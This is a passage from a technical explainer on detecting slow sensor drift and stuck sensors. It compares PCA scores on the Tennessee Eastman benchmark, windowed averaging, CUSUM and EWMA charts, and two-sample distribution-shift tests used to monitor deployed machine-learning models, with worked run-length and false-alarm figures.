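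The engineer can check this before any fault happens. For a single sensor, ‖ξ̃‖² is that sensor's diagonal entry in the matrix I − PPᵀ, and the entries for all sensors add up to the number of discarded directions. For the aircraft, the 18 entries add up to 4, an average of 0.22 per sensor. A sensor with an entry near zero has no useful cross-check in the model, so SPE will not detect its drift.

In a simulation of a sensor offset, the two scores behaved as the formulas predict. Lv, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Fault Detection using Projections of Mutual Information Matrix*, simulated five sensors driven by three hidden sources and added a sudden, lasting offset to one sensor. They used dynamic PCA, which treats the previous few samples as extra sensors so that the model also learns how readings follow one another. SPE alarmed on 99.7% of the faulty samples and T² on 51%. Both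 scores also alarmed on 17% to 18% of the normal samples, against a planned 5%, probably because the simulated readings were nonlinear and correlated in time. A detector with that false-alarm rate would be useless in a control room, however well it caught the fault.

### Faults 3, 9 and 13

Results on the Tennessee Eastman plant depend heavily on the fault. *Learnable Faster Kernel-PCA for Nonlinear Fault Detection* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used kernel PCA, which computes T² and SPE after a nonlinear transformation of the readings. Each limit was set so that about 1% of normal samples should exceed it. Lv and colleagues used dynamic PCA with a 2% limit and longer test files. Both studies used the 33 ordinary readings and valve signals. The figures are percentages of faulty samples that raised an alarm.

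| Fault | Kernel PCA, T² / SPE (Ren and colleagues) | Dynamic PCA, T² / SPE (Lv and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 3: step in D feed temperature | 10.9 / 13.8 | Left out |
| 9: random variation in D feed temperature | 6.9 / 9.9 | Left out |
| 4: step in reactor cooling-water temperature | 100 / 97.9 | 11.6 / 100 |
| 13: slow drift in reaction speed | 95.3 / 94.9 | 98.6 / 92.3 |
| 14: sticking reactor cooling valve | 100 / 100 | 99.9 / 99.9 |

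Ren and colleagues note that researchers usually exclude fault 15, the sticking condenser valve, along with faults 3 and 9, and leave all three out of their own averages.

Some of the few detections of faults 3 and 9 are probably false alarms. On the 160 normal samples that open the test file for fault 12, the same kernel PCA exceeded its T² limit on 7% of samples and its SPE limit on 10%, when each rate should have been 1%. Ren and colleagues' neural-network version, which raised fewer false alarms on most files, alarmed on only about 5% of samples for fault 3 and 4% for fault 9 when it combined the two scores.

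Faults 3, 9 and 15 may be hard to detect simply because they are small compared with the plant's ordinary variation. Ren and colleagues instead call them incipient and attribute the difficulty to their extremely complicated mechanisms. But an incipient fault starts too small to notice and then grows, whereas fault 3 is a step in the temperature of one feed, which doesn't grow. None of the 33 variables measures that temperature. Its effect has to pass through a reactor that generates its own heat and has a feedback loop controlling its temperature, so probably only a slight change in cooling reaches the instruments. In the detectability condition, f is too small even if ξ points in a visible direction.

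Fault 4 is also a step in a temperature that nobody measures, and PCA catches it almost every time. The difference is that this fault acts directly on the reactor's cooling water. The feedback loop changes the cooling-water flow to return the reactor to its target temperature, and it has to hold the flow at the new level as long as the fault lasts. The reactor's temperature reading then looks normal, but the flow no longer fits the other readings. This would explain why dynamic PCA detected the fault on every sample with SPE and hardly at all with T². *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) breaks down an alarm for fault 4 by variable, and the reactor's cooling-water flow contributes far more than any other. In the hand calculation, the chiller's power reading likewise revealed a fault that the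 loop had hidden from the thermometer.

Sticking valves show a similar contrast. In fault 14, the sticking valve regulates reactor temperature and has to move constantly, and PCA detects the fault on nearly every sample. The condenser valve in fault 15 may seldom need to move, in which case sticking would have little effect.

Fault 13 is slow only at first. If all the misses fell at the start, kernel PCA's T² missed the first 38 of 800 faulty samples, or a little under two hours, and alarmed throughout the remaining 38 hours. A change in reaction speed alters how much heat the reactor gives off and how much gas it uses up. The unreacted gas returns to the reactor through the separator and compressor, so the change spreads to pressures, flows, levels and valve positions across the plant. The size of a fault is the length of the whole vector fξ, so if 20 variables each move by 0.5σ, the fault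 has size 2.2σ, although no single reading looks unusual.

The drift also becomes large enough for much cruder methods to detect. Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared five detectors, one of which alarmed when any variable moved more than three standard deviations from its average. On the fault 13 file, this rule correctly classified 82.5% of samples as normal or faulty, compared with 79.1% for a multi-scale version of PCA and 80.0% for an autoencoder. A set of linear regressions that predicted each variable from all the others (93.3%) and a recurrent neural network (95.0%) did best. Fault 13 is a poor test of sensitivity to small offsets because individual readings eventually leave their normal range.

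### No sensor drift on the list

The most relevant entry for this subject, "slow drift", is a change in the process. *Exercise 14*, a control exercise that uses the same model, calls it catalyst drift. The sensors measure the change accurately, and the detector catches it because many readings move together. But when a sensor drifts, only one reading may be wrong.

None of the other identified faults is a sensor fault either. They concern feeds, cooling water, reactions and valves, and the "sticking" faults are in valves. Of the five unknown faults, Lv and colleagues describe 16, 17 and 18 as deviations in heat transfer in the stripper, reactor and condenser. Faults 19 and 20 remain unidentified, so the list alone doesn't rule out a sensor fault in either.

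A high score on this benchmark therefore shows that a detector can notice certain changes in a chemical plant when every instrument works, but it is weak evidence that the detector can notice sensor drift. A detector could get nearly all of its score from T²-like movements across many variables and still be unable to cross-check a particular flow meter.

Faults in the standard test files also last only 40 hours. An instrument drifting at 0.025σ a day would move by only 0.04σ in that time, and SPE's alarm rate in the three-sensor example would stay very close to 1%. To study slow sensor drift on this plant, a researcher would have to add an offset to one sensor at a time and either run the simulation for months or start with the offset already in place. If the sensor feeds a control loop, the offset must be added before the controller reads the measurement, because adding it to the recorded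 data afterwards would leave out the loop's response.

Leaving out the hardest faults also raises the published averages. Kernel PCA's combined score detected an average of 92.6% of faulty samples over the 18 faults that Ren and colleagues counted. Including their figures for faults 3 and 9 lowers the average to about 84%. Ammar Khodja and colleagues omit faults 3, 9 and 15 without comment and state that their regression method reached 80% to 100%, but their table shows it between 65% and 70% on five of the remaining 17 faults. Comparing detectors on this plant, including the newer deep networks, therefore requires checking which faults each average includes.

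### Averaging over a window

Averaging the readings before computing T² or SPE makes a small offset easier to detect, because it reduces the noise but not the offset. Averaging W independent samples cuts the variance of normal readings to 1/W of its original value. Averaging the scores instead would be less effective, because squaring each noisy reading discards the sign of the offset.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2020), in *Detection and Detectability of Intermittent Faults*, work out the T² version. If a single sample has the limit δ² and the training set has N independent samples, the limit for an average of W samples is

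δ_W² = δ²(N + W)/(W(N + 1)).

The detectability condition has the same form as before, but now compares the scaled size of the fault with 2δ_W. The guarantee still holds only if the normal part of the average stays within its limit. With a very large training set, the smallest offset that is certain to be detected falls by a factor of √W. With N = 1,000, no window can bring it below about 3% of the single-sample value, because the training average has a small error of its own. For the flow meter in the example, that floor is 0.19σ. The same derivation works for SPE, since an average of the residuals shrinks in the same way.

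A drift adds one complication. Its average offset over the last W samples is close to the offset half a window ago. If f₁ is the smallest certain offset for a single sample and r is the drift per sample, certain detection comes after about

f₁/(r√W) + W/2

samples. A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The best compromise is W = (f₁/r)^(2/3), and detection then comes after 1.5W samples. At five-minute sampling and a drift of 0.025σ a day, the best window for the flow meter is about 1,700 samples, or 5.9 days, and T² is certain to alarm by day 9. Without averaging, it took until day 243. For thermometer 1, SPE needs a window of two and a half days and alarms by day 4, where it previously took 65. These times assume a large training set, and they also assume that the samples are independent, which is much harder to satisfy.

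In a real plant, slow changes and feedback loops make each sample resemble the one before. *Detection of Intermittent Faults Based on an Optimally Weighted Moving Average*, a second paper by the same group (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2020), points out that the usual theory of smoothing holds only for independent data. This applies to both the plain average and the exponentially weighted one, which gives the newest sample a weight λ and, if the data are independent, reduces the variance to λ/(2 − λ) of its original value.

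Suppose neighbouring flow readings correlate at 0.95, and the correlation fades by the same factor with every further step. The variance of a long average is then about 39 times what the formula for independent samples gives, so 1,700 samples reduce noise only as much as about 44 independent ones would. The best window grows to about 20 days, and certain detection moves from day 9 to day 30. The engineer also has to allow for the correlation when setting the alarm limit, because a limit calculated for independent samples would be far too low and would raise alarms almost continually.

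To address this, the group chooses the weights inside the window from the measured correlations. They prove that equal weights are best for independent samples, whatever the direction of the fault, and find that correlated samples need different weights. Both papers deal with intermittent faults, which come and go and stay roughly constant in size while they last. A fault shorter than the window gets diluted, so the first paper runs several window lengths at once. Dilution matters less for a steady drift, which doesn't end, but the drift's offset is larger in newer samples, so weights that suit a constant fault may not suit a drift.

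Results on the Tennessee Eastman plant suggest that monitoring over a window of samples helps with smaller faults. One method that Lv and colleagues tested tracks the average, variance and shape of the PCA coordinates over 100 samples, or five hours. On fault 10, a random variation in a feed temperature, it alarmed on 96.6% of faulty samples, compared with 21.7% for dynamic PCA with T² and 51.6% with SPE. On fault 16 it alarmed on 99.8%, compared with 15.4% and 52.4%. It made little difference on fault 13, which dynamic PCA already detected. The method also responds to changes in variance and shape, so averaging doesn't explain all of the gain.

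A 20-day window also gives the true flow time to change, and T² responds to that just as it does to a drifting meter.

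## CUSUM and EWMA charts on a drifting instrument

An averaging window has a fixed length, which the engineer must choose without knowing how fast the sensor will drift. Two charts from factory quality control avoid this by updating a running number with every reading. E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) in 1954, and S. W. Roberts introduced the exponentially weighted moving average chart (EWMA) in 1959. Both need almost no computing and detect small lasting offsets far better than any test of single readings.

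### The two running numbers

The upper CUSUM starts at zero and changes with each standardised reading x:

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k).

The chart alarms when C exceeds a limit h. A second sum, with the sign of x reversed, catches downward offsets. The allowance k makes the sum fall on average while the sensor is healthy. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) gives the usual rule that k should be half the offset δ the engineer wants to catch. The rule comes from the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a reading fits the shifted bell curve than the healthy one. Its logarithm is δ(x − δ/2), so x − k with k = δ/2 is the evidence from one reading, up to a constant factor. A sum below zero only means that recent readings look normal, and resetting it to zero discards that old evidence.

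The EWMA is a weighted average in which old readings gradually lose influence:

Zₙ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)Zₙ₋₁.

The chart alarms when Z leaves the band ±L√(λ/(2 − λ)), which is L standard deviations of Z if the readings are independent. A small λ makes Z depend on readings from further back. With λ = 1, the chart compares each reading with ±L, which is the ordinary limit chart that Walter Shewhart introduced in 1924.

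Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, work through 19 simulated readings, the last nine of which are offset by about 1σ. The table covers the first six offset readings. The CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 5, and the EWMA uses λ = 0.25 and L = 3, which gives it a limit of 1.134.

| Sample | Reading | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.20 |
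| 12 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.27 |
| 13 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.86 |
| 14 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.82 |
| 15 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 5.1, alarm | 1.17, alarm |

The highest reading is 2.6, so a chart with limits at ±3.09σ stays silent through all 19 samples.

### How long until an alarm

Engineers compare such charts by run length, the number of samples until an alarm. A good chart has a long average run length when the sensor is healthy and a short one when it is faulty. A limit chart that alarms on 0.27% of normal samples has an average run length of 1/0.0027, or about 370. The calculation is harder for charts with memory. Lucas and Saccucci divide the band between the EWMA's limits into narrow strips, calculate the probability of moving from each strip to every other in one sample, and use these probabilities to compute the average run length.

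The software company JMP compares average run lengths for the 3σ limit chart and the CUSUM, and Lucas and Saccucci compare those for the CUSUM and an EWMA with the same false-alarm run length. The last figure for the limit chart can be calculated directly from the normal distribution.

| Constant offset | 3σ limits | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.133, L = 2.856 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
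| 0.25σ | 281 | 139 | 116 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 33 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

With one reading every five minutes, the CUSUM detects a 0.5σ offset after about three hours and the limit chart after about thirteen. The limit chart is faster only for large offsets. The CUSUM and EWMA perform almost the same, and Lucas and Saccucci suggest choosing between them on non-statistical grounds, such as which one the plant already uses. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) finds that charts that smooth the readings two or three times are not worth the effort, because a plain EWMA matches them on a change at the start of monitoring and performs better on a later change.

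A run length of 465 samples is only 1.6 days at this sampling rate, and these are averages. False alarms arrive almost at random, so one healthy chart in ten would alarm within the first 50 samples. Raising h fixes this cheaply. For a one-sided CUSUM on a healthy sensor, a standard approximation to the average run length is

(e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1)/(2k²), with b = h + 1.166.

Running both the upper and lower CUSUM halves the average number of samples between false alarms. The approximation then gives 469 samples for h = 5, close to the tabulated 465, and about 70,000 samples, or eight months, for h = 10. Raising h from 5 to 10 also increases the delay in detecting a 1σ offset from about 10 samples to about 20.

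Accumulating evidence is attractive mainly because the false-alarm run length grows exponentially with h, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) shows that a delay logarithmic in the false-alarm run length is possible for every fixed positive shift in the mean, although the constants get worse as the shift shrinks. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) recounts Moustakides's result that no rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. The proof requires independent readings, known distributions before and after the change, and a change that happens all at once.

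### An offset that grows

Suppose the offset grows by r per sample. Without noise, the CUSUM stays at zero until the offset reaches k, which takes k/r samples. After that the sum grows as half of r times the square of the elapsed time, and it reaches h after another √(2h/r) samples. The alarm therefore comes after about

t = k/r + √(2h/r).

For k = 0.5, h = 10 and r = 0.001σ, the delay t is about 640 samples, and false alarms are tens of thousands of samples apart. With h = 5, the delay is 600 samples, but the average time to a false alarm is only 465 samples, so the chart seems useless at that setting.

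The formula is too pessimistic, though. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2009) estimates run lengths under steady drift, and Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* lists its figures for CUSUM charts. These are all for one-sided charts that average about 1,730 samples between false alarms. With k = 0.5 and h = 5.62, a drift of 0.001σ per sample triggers an alarm after 275 samples on average, but the formula gives 606. The formula assumes that an offset below k has no effect, but a constant offset of 0.25σ cuts this chart's average run length from about 1,730 samples to about 200, because less noise is then needed to push the statistic to h.

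Gan's 1992 method for such calculations starts far along the drift, where the offset is so large that an alarm is imminent, and works back one sample at a time to the beginning. The table gives Zou and colleagues' results for two CUSUM charts and Knoth's results for one EWMA chart, from *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*. The last column is the drift multiplied by the delay in the second column.

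| Drift per sample | CUSUM, k = 0.25 | CUSUM, k = 0.75 | EWMA, λ = 0.035 | Offset at alarm, k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005σ | 345 | 470 | 317 | 0.17σ |
| 0.001σ | 231 | 317 | 215 | 0.23σ |
| 0.01σ | 57 | 69 | 56 | 0.57σ |
| 0.1σ | 15 | 14 | 16 | 1.5σ |

A slower drift takes longer to detect, but the sensor is less wrong when the alarm comes. The theory of Liang and colleagues explains the pattern. They allow the change to keep growing after it starts, and they show that as false alarms become rare, the shortest possible delay is the time the accumulated evidence takes to reach the logarithm of the false-alarm run length γ. An offset b contributes b²/2 per sample, so a linear drift has contributed about r²n³/6 after n samples, and the shortest delay is roughly

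(6 ln γ / r²)^(1/3).

Making the drift ten times slower therefore makes the delay 4.6 times longer and cuts the offset at the alarm by more than half. The formula predicts the delay itself only roughly. For r = 0.001σ and γ = 1,730 it gives 355 samples, more than the charts in the table need, because it holds only in the limit of very rare false alarms.

Liang and colleagues also describe a chart that reaches this limit. For each recent sample, it adds up the evidence that a drift of the expected shape began there, and it alarms when the largest total passes a threshold. For a linear drift, this gives newer readings more weight. An ordinary CUSUM with the best k for the drift rate is only 4% slower to first order, since its delay is proportional to 1.5 × 2^(1/3), or 1.89, against 6^(1/3), or 1.82, for the limit. A poor choice of k adds more delay. In the table, the chart with k = 0.75 takes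 37% longer than the one with k = 0.25 at a drift of 0.001σ.

A real instrument may drift far more slowly than any rate in the table. At five-minute sampling, 0.025σ a day is about 0.00009σ per sample. Knoth reproduces Gan's 1991 figures for EWMA charts with 500 samples between false alarms. At a drift of 0.0001σ per sample, their average run lengths are between 424 and 482 samples, so nearly all of the alarms would have occurred without the drift. Such a chart's memory is too short for a fault that takes a month to develop, and the remedy is a smaller k and a larger h.

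With k = 0.05 and h = 68, a two-sided CUSUM gives about one false alarm a year. Under a drift of 0.025σ a day, the noise-free formula predicts an alarm after 1,830 samples, on day 6.4, when the offset is 0.16σ. Half of all alarms come by then, because the total excess of the readings over k since the offset passed k is h on average, and the chart's sum is at least as large as that total. A limit chart with the same false alarm rate needs limits at ±4.43σ, and half of its alarms come after day 37, when the thermometer is off by more than 0.9σ.

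This is the best case for accumulating evidence. A detector looking at single readings would almost never notice the 0.16σ offset. At that offset, the 1% test from the thermometer example alarms on about 1.1% of readings.

The chart also catches most stuck values, which a distance score misses. If the thermometer sticks at s, one of the two sums grows by |s| − k with every sample. For a thermometer stuck 1σ from the average, the sum reaches h = 68 after 72 samples, or six hours. The chart misses only values within k of the average. A thermometer that sticks at a random moment has a 4% chance of being in that range for k = 0.05, and a 38% chance for the textbook k = 0.5.

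### Accumulating a detector's score

Engineers could also accumulate the output of an out-of-distribution detector. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration do this for medical images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024). A network extracts features from each image, and a chart tracks their distance from the training average. They found 3σ limits effective for flagging individual images and CUSUM quick at picking up subtle, persistent changes. When the share of unfamiliar images in a simulated stream of 100 chest X-rays a day rose from 0–1% to 3–5%, the charts detected the change within two days.

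Their stream contained a few images that were plainly the wrong kind, and the drift was an increase in how often they appeared. When a thermometer drifts, every reading is slightly wrong but still looks ordinary. Accumulating a distance score detects this kind of drift slowly because, like averaging T² or SPE scores, it discards the sign of the offset. An offset of b standard deviations raises the average of x² by b², and x² has a standard deviation of √2, so the evidence per sample is b⁴/4, compared with b²/2 for the signed reading. The distance score therefore needs 2/b² times as many samples to collect the same evidence, which is 8 times as many at 0.5σ and 32 times at 0.25σ. The same holds for the ensemble disagreement and predictive variance of the straight line in the thermometer example. An engineer who has the signed readings should chart those instead.

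### Readings that resemble the ones before

All the run lengths so far assume independent readings. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) warns that standard average run length calculations are wrong when each reading depends on earlier ones. This is an old problem. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) cites a 1991 paper by Harris and Ross on control charts for correlated observations and a 1995 paper by Runger and colleagues on CUSUM charts of residuals.

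A correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring readings, as in the flow-meter example, multiplies the variance of a long sum by (1 + 0.95)/(1 − 0.95), or 39. The readings have the same mean and σ as before, so a histogram doesn't show the correlation. But the chart with k = 0.05 and h = 68, designed to give one false alarm a year, would now give more than one a day.

Correlation also makes the baseline less accurate. The average of a thousand logged readings, about three and a half days' worth, has an error of about 0.03σ if the readings are independent and about 0.2σ if their correlation is 0.95. An error in the baseline looks the same on a chart as an offset in the sensor, so if the error is larger than k, the chart will eventually alarm on a healthy thermometer. At that correlation, reducing the error to 0.05σ takes about 15,600 readings, or 54 days. A thermometer already drifting at 0.025σ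 a day would move by 1.35σ in that time, and the baseline would end up somewhere within that range.

An engineer who knows the correlation can restore the false-alarm rate by widening the limits. For one false alarm a year with k = 0.1, h has to be about 920. By the noise-free formula, the alarm then comes on day 20, when the offset is 0.5σ. Correlation of this kind therefore makes detection about three times slower, but the offset at the alarm is still smaller than the 0.75σ of the strongest drift in Windmann and colleagues' benchmark. A thermometer stuck at 1σ now takes three and a half days to trigger an alarm instead of six hours.

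Slower sampling gives much the same result. Readings five hours apart have a correlation of only about 0.05, so the standard tables nearly apply, but sampling at that interval discards 59 of every 60 readings. Daily averages use all of them. With the same correlation between readings, a daily average has a standard deviation of 0.36σ and is almost independent of the next day's. A drift of 0.025σ a day is 0.07 of the daily average's standard deviation per sample. Interpolating in the figures from Zou and colleagues gives an alarm after about 19 days, with some 1,730 days between false alarms on the chart for that direction. The estimate for the wider limits was 20 days, and the agreement is reassuring because the two methods differ.

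Lucas and Saccucci note that in many chemical processes, variation occurs both within a group of samples taken together and between groups. Averaging more samples per group reduces only the variation within groups.

Another way to handle correlation is to chart the residuals of a model that predicts each reading from the previous one. In the example, the prediction is 0.95 times the last reading. The residuals are independent, so the standard run lengths are valid for them. But the model also removes most of the offset. If the thermometer reads too high by b, the prediction is too high by 0.95b, and the residual shifts by only 0.05b. The residuals have a standard deviation of 0.31σ, so a 1σ offset becomes a shift of 0.16 standard deviations. On a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, that shift shortens the average run length only from 465 to about 250.

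A sudden jump is much easier to catch this way, because the first residual after it contains the whole offset while the prediction is still based on a good reading. For a 1σ jump, that residual is 3.2 standard deviations. A slow drift never produces such a residual, so comparisons of charts on correlated data that use level shifts may be a poor guide to how the charts perform on drift. Even for level shifts, the best chart can depend on the process. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* cites a 2017 study that found this for limit, EWMA and CUSUM charts on three kinds of correlated process.

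### A normal level that wanders

Readings whose correlation fades still return to a fixed average, but many plant quantities don't have one. A flow depends on demand, and a cooling-water temperature depends on the weather. A yearly cycle that swings 1σ either side of its average climbs by 0.017σ a day at its steepest, close to the 0.025σ-a-day drift that the chart is supposed to catch. No choice of h separates the two, because both raise the sum day after day.

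Irregular wandering is just as bad. Suppose the true temperature takes a random step of 0.1σ each day and has no tendency to return. After 20 days a healthy thermometer's reading has typically moved by 0.45σ, nearly as far as the offset at which the chart with h = 920 alarms. The drift grows in proportion to time and the wandering with its square root, so the drift doesn't match the typical wandering until day 16. An engineer could instead chart the daily steps, which have a fixed average. A drift of 0.025σ a day then adds (0.025/0.1)²/2, or 0.031, of evidence a day. For one false alarm a year, the standard formula for a constant shift gives a delay of about 190 days, by which time the thermometer is off by 4.7σ and the controller has been acting on badly wrong readings for months.

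*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) handles the wandering by defining the normal state as a class of distributions, such as all those with a mean of at most m. The detection delay then depends on how far the faulty distribution lies from the nearest member of the class. For Gaussian data, the evidence per sample from an offset b falls from b²/2 to (b − m)²/2. If the engineer accepts any level up to 0.5σ as normal, an offset of 0.75σ takes nine times as long to detect, and an offset below 0.5σ never counts as a change. The paper gives sensor drift as a reason for using such a broad class, but in its setting the anomaly is something else. If the drift is itself the fault, including it in the normal class prevents the detector from flagging it.

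A more flexible residual model can also hide the drift. If the plant's level wanders, good forecasts rely heavily on recent readings, so they follow the drift. If the forecast is an EWMA with λ = 0.1, the residual under a steady drift of r per sample settles at r/λ, which is less than 0.001σ for a drift of 0.025σ a day. The residual stays at that level however large the offset grows. A reference window that moves with the data has a similar effect.

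J. S. Hunter had proposed choosing the λ that gives the smallest one-step forecast error on past data. Lucas and Saccucci disagreed, arguing that the engineer should choose λ to guard against future shifts, whatever the past data look like. In a plant with a wandering level, Hunter's rule would favour a large λ, and the chart would then have little memory with which to detect a small offset.

As with the chiller and pipe thermometers, the engineer can cancel the wandering by charting the difference between two instruments' readings. Two thermometers that correlate at 0.95 have a difference with a standard deviation of about 0.32σ. If that difference has a stable average and the same correlation from sample to sample as before, a CUSUM with one false alarm a year would detect a drift of 0.025σ a day in one of them by about day 10, at an offset of 0.24σ, regardless of changes in the water temperature.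 The engineer would have to restart the chart from a new baseline after every recalibration.

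## Distribution-shift tests on deployed machine-learning models

A CUSUM chart tracks one number whose normal average the engineer knows. Teams that run machine-learning models for banks, hospitals or online shops have many inputs with irregular distributions, so they tend to use a more general method. Their monitoring software keeps a sample of past inputs (the reference window), collects recent inputs (the current window) and tests whether both could have come from the same distribution. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) traces this method to a 2004 paper by Kifer and colleagues. The method doesn't require knowing the right answer for any input, so an engineer could also use the software to monitor the sensors of a learned controller.

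### Three ways to compare two windows

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two windows of readings from one sensor at a time. For every value v, it computes the share of readings below v in each window, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. The Cramér–von Mises test adds up the squared gaps over all the readings. *Distribution Shift*, a guide to the DataEval data-checking library, recommends Cramér–von Mises for gradual sensor ageing because it has more power to detect subtle changes spread across the whole distribution.

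Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all sensors at once. It uses a similarity function k that is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With a and a′ drawn from the reference window and c and c′ from the current one,

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(c, c′) − 2 · average k(a, c).

The test statistic is zero if the distributions match and positive if they differ in any way. To set the alarm limit, the software pools the two windows, splits the pool at random many times, and checks how often a random split gives a value as large as the original split did.

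An advantage of tests on whole windows over the single-reading scores in the thermometer example is that they should detect a stuck sensor almost at once, even at its average value. If a thermometer sticks at any value, at least half of the reference readings lie to one side of it, so the KS gap is at least 0.5. With a long reference window, the 5% limit for m independent readings is about 1.36/√m, which drops below 0.5 at eight readings. But a healthy thermometer read every five minutes may also stay near one value for 40 minutes, so in practice the window has to be much longer than eight readings.

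### How far a sensor must drift

Drift is harder to catch. An offset of b standard deviations shifts the whole bell curve, and the largest gap between the original and shifted cumulative distributions is 2Φ(b/2) − 1. When this gap equals the limit, at least half of the windows raise an alarm, and the table lists the offset at which this happens. It assumes independent readings and a long, fixed reference. The last column covers 50 sensors tested separately, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less (the Bonferroni correction).

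| Readings in the current window | One sensor tested | 50 sensors tested |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.88σ | 1.3σ |
| 64 | 0.43σ | 0.62σ |
| 288 (one day) | 0.20σ | 0.29σ |
| 2,016 (one week) | 0.08σ | 0.11σ |

A window of 16 readings would usually miss a drift of 0.75σ, the strongest in Windmann and colleagues' benchmark. Without a correction for multiple testing, the chance of at least one false alarm among 50 independent sensors is 92% per window. The correction requires about twice as many readings for the same sensitivity.

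Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, measured how window size affects shift detection on real data. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others. The shift lowered one network's accuracy from 98.2% to 84.4%. They ran eight two-sample tests from two software libraries on the network's internal features, with windows of 16, 32 and 64 images, and recorded the share of shifted windows each test flagged. Larger windows generally improved detection, but the size of the improvement varied widely between tests. The Cramér–von Mises test had a consistently high detection rate even at 16 images, while a test using the Hellinger distance did poorly until the windows were larger. The results also varied between networks and photo collections.

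Scores for single images did much worse on the same shift, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. At a true-positive rate of 95%, the false-positive rate was between 83% and 88%.

These numbers are probably optimistic for a drifting instrument, because a switch to another photo collection is abrupt and changes many features at once. The detection rate is also calculated only on shifted windows, so a test that alarmed on every window would score 100%.

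### A reference that moves

The table applies to a fixed reference window, which raises alarms at every change of season. Many systems therefore move the reference window along with the current one. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) describes both fixed and moving references and uses them on different data. In its moving version, the reference is the W samples just before the current window.

A test that compares current readings with a reference window L samples earlier can miss slow drift because both windows contain the offset that had already built up. If the sensor drifts by r per sample, the window averages differ by rL on average, however long the drift has lasted. For example, if a sensor drifts by 0.025σ a day, where σ is the standard deviation of a single reading, adjacent one-day windows differ by 0.025σ on average. Even if each window has 288 independent readings, random variation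 in that difference has a standard deviation of 0.083σ. A 5% test then raises an alarm on 6.0% of days, against 5% for a healthy sensor. After a year the sensor is 9σ off and the alarm rate is still 6.0%.

Longer windows make drift easier to detect. With a week in each window, the averages differ by 0.175σ, which a test would nearly always detect if the readings were independent. With the correlation of 0.95 used for the CUSUM charts, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 14% per comparison, and weather can easily shift the average by 0.175σ from one week to the next.

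The same problem is worse when a sensor is stuck. Once the moving reference contains only stuck readings, the two windows are identical and the alarm stops.

The apparent size of a change depends on where the record is cut as well as on the process. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) simulate a variable whose mean rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps, with a scatter of 1, and cut the record in two at different places. A cut in the middle, the usual choice, gives halves whose averages differ by only 5. An early cut captures the starting state well but the final state badly, and a late cut does the reverse.

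ADWIN, a widely used detector, monitors a model's errors, tries many ways of splitting its window, and raises an alarm when two parts differ enough. *When to Retrain* (2026) tested it as a trigger for retraining. In 27 gradual-drift configurations where the model also updated itself after every sample, ADWIN triggered no retraining because the updates kept the errors too steady. Even with a fixed model whose errors visibly climbed, it used only 30% of the retraining budget under gradual drift, because the errors rose too slowly to produce a sharp enough contrast between two parts of the window. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), small windows generally suit sudden changes and may miss gradual ones, while large windows may miss rapid changes.

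### Testing every day

Monitoring software repeats its test for as long as the model runs, and each repeat adds to the chance of a false alarm. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, simulated this with data from a normal distribution that never changed. They tested the average at the 5% level after 20 readings, again after 21, and so on up to 100, for 81 tests in all. At least one false alarm occurred in 23% of the simulations. If each test had used a separate sample, the figure would have been 98.4%.

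A change-point model can control the false-alarm rate. After each new reading, it splits the record so far at every possible point, computes a two-sample statistic for each split, and compares the largest with a limit. The limits rise over time to keep the chance of a first false alarm the same at each step. Because the method keeps the start of the record, a drift's effect on the statistic continues to grow.

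*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) measured false alarms with tools that many companies use. Singh kept a fixed reference and drew a daily batch for 30 simulated days from a public data set of about 30,000 people with 14 features, and repeated this five times. In a second experiment, Singh gradually raised everyone's age over ten days, by a total of 5, 10, 15 or 20 years. The population stability index (PSI) in the table sorts a feature's values into ten bins, multiplies the difference between each bin's shares in the two windows by the logarithm of their ratio, and adds up the results. Least-squares density difference (LSDD) is related to MMD, and adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell the two windows apart.

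| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batch of 50 | False-alarm days in 30, batch of 200 | Drift days flagged, 5 years | Drift days flagged, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
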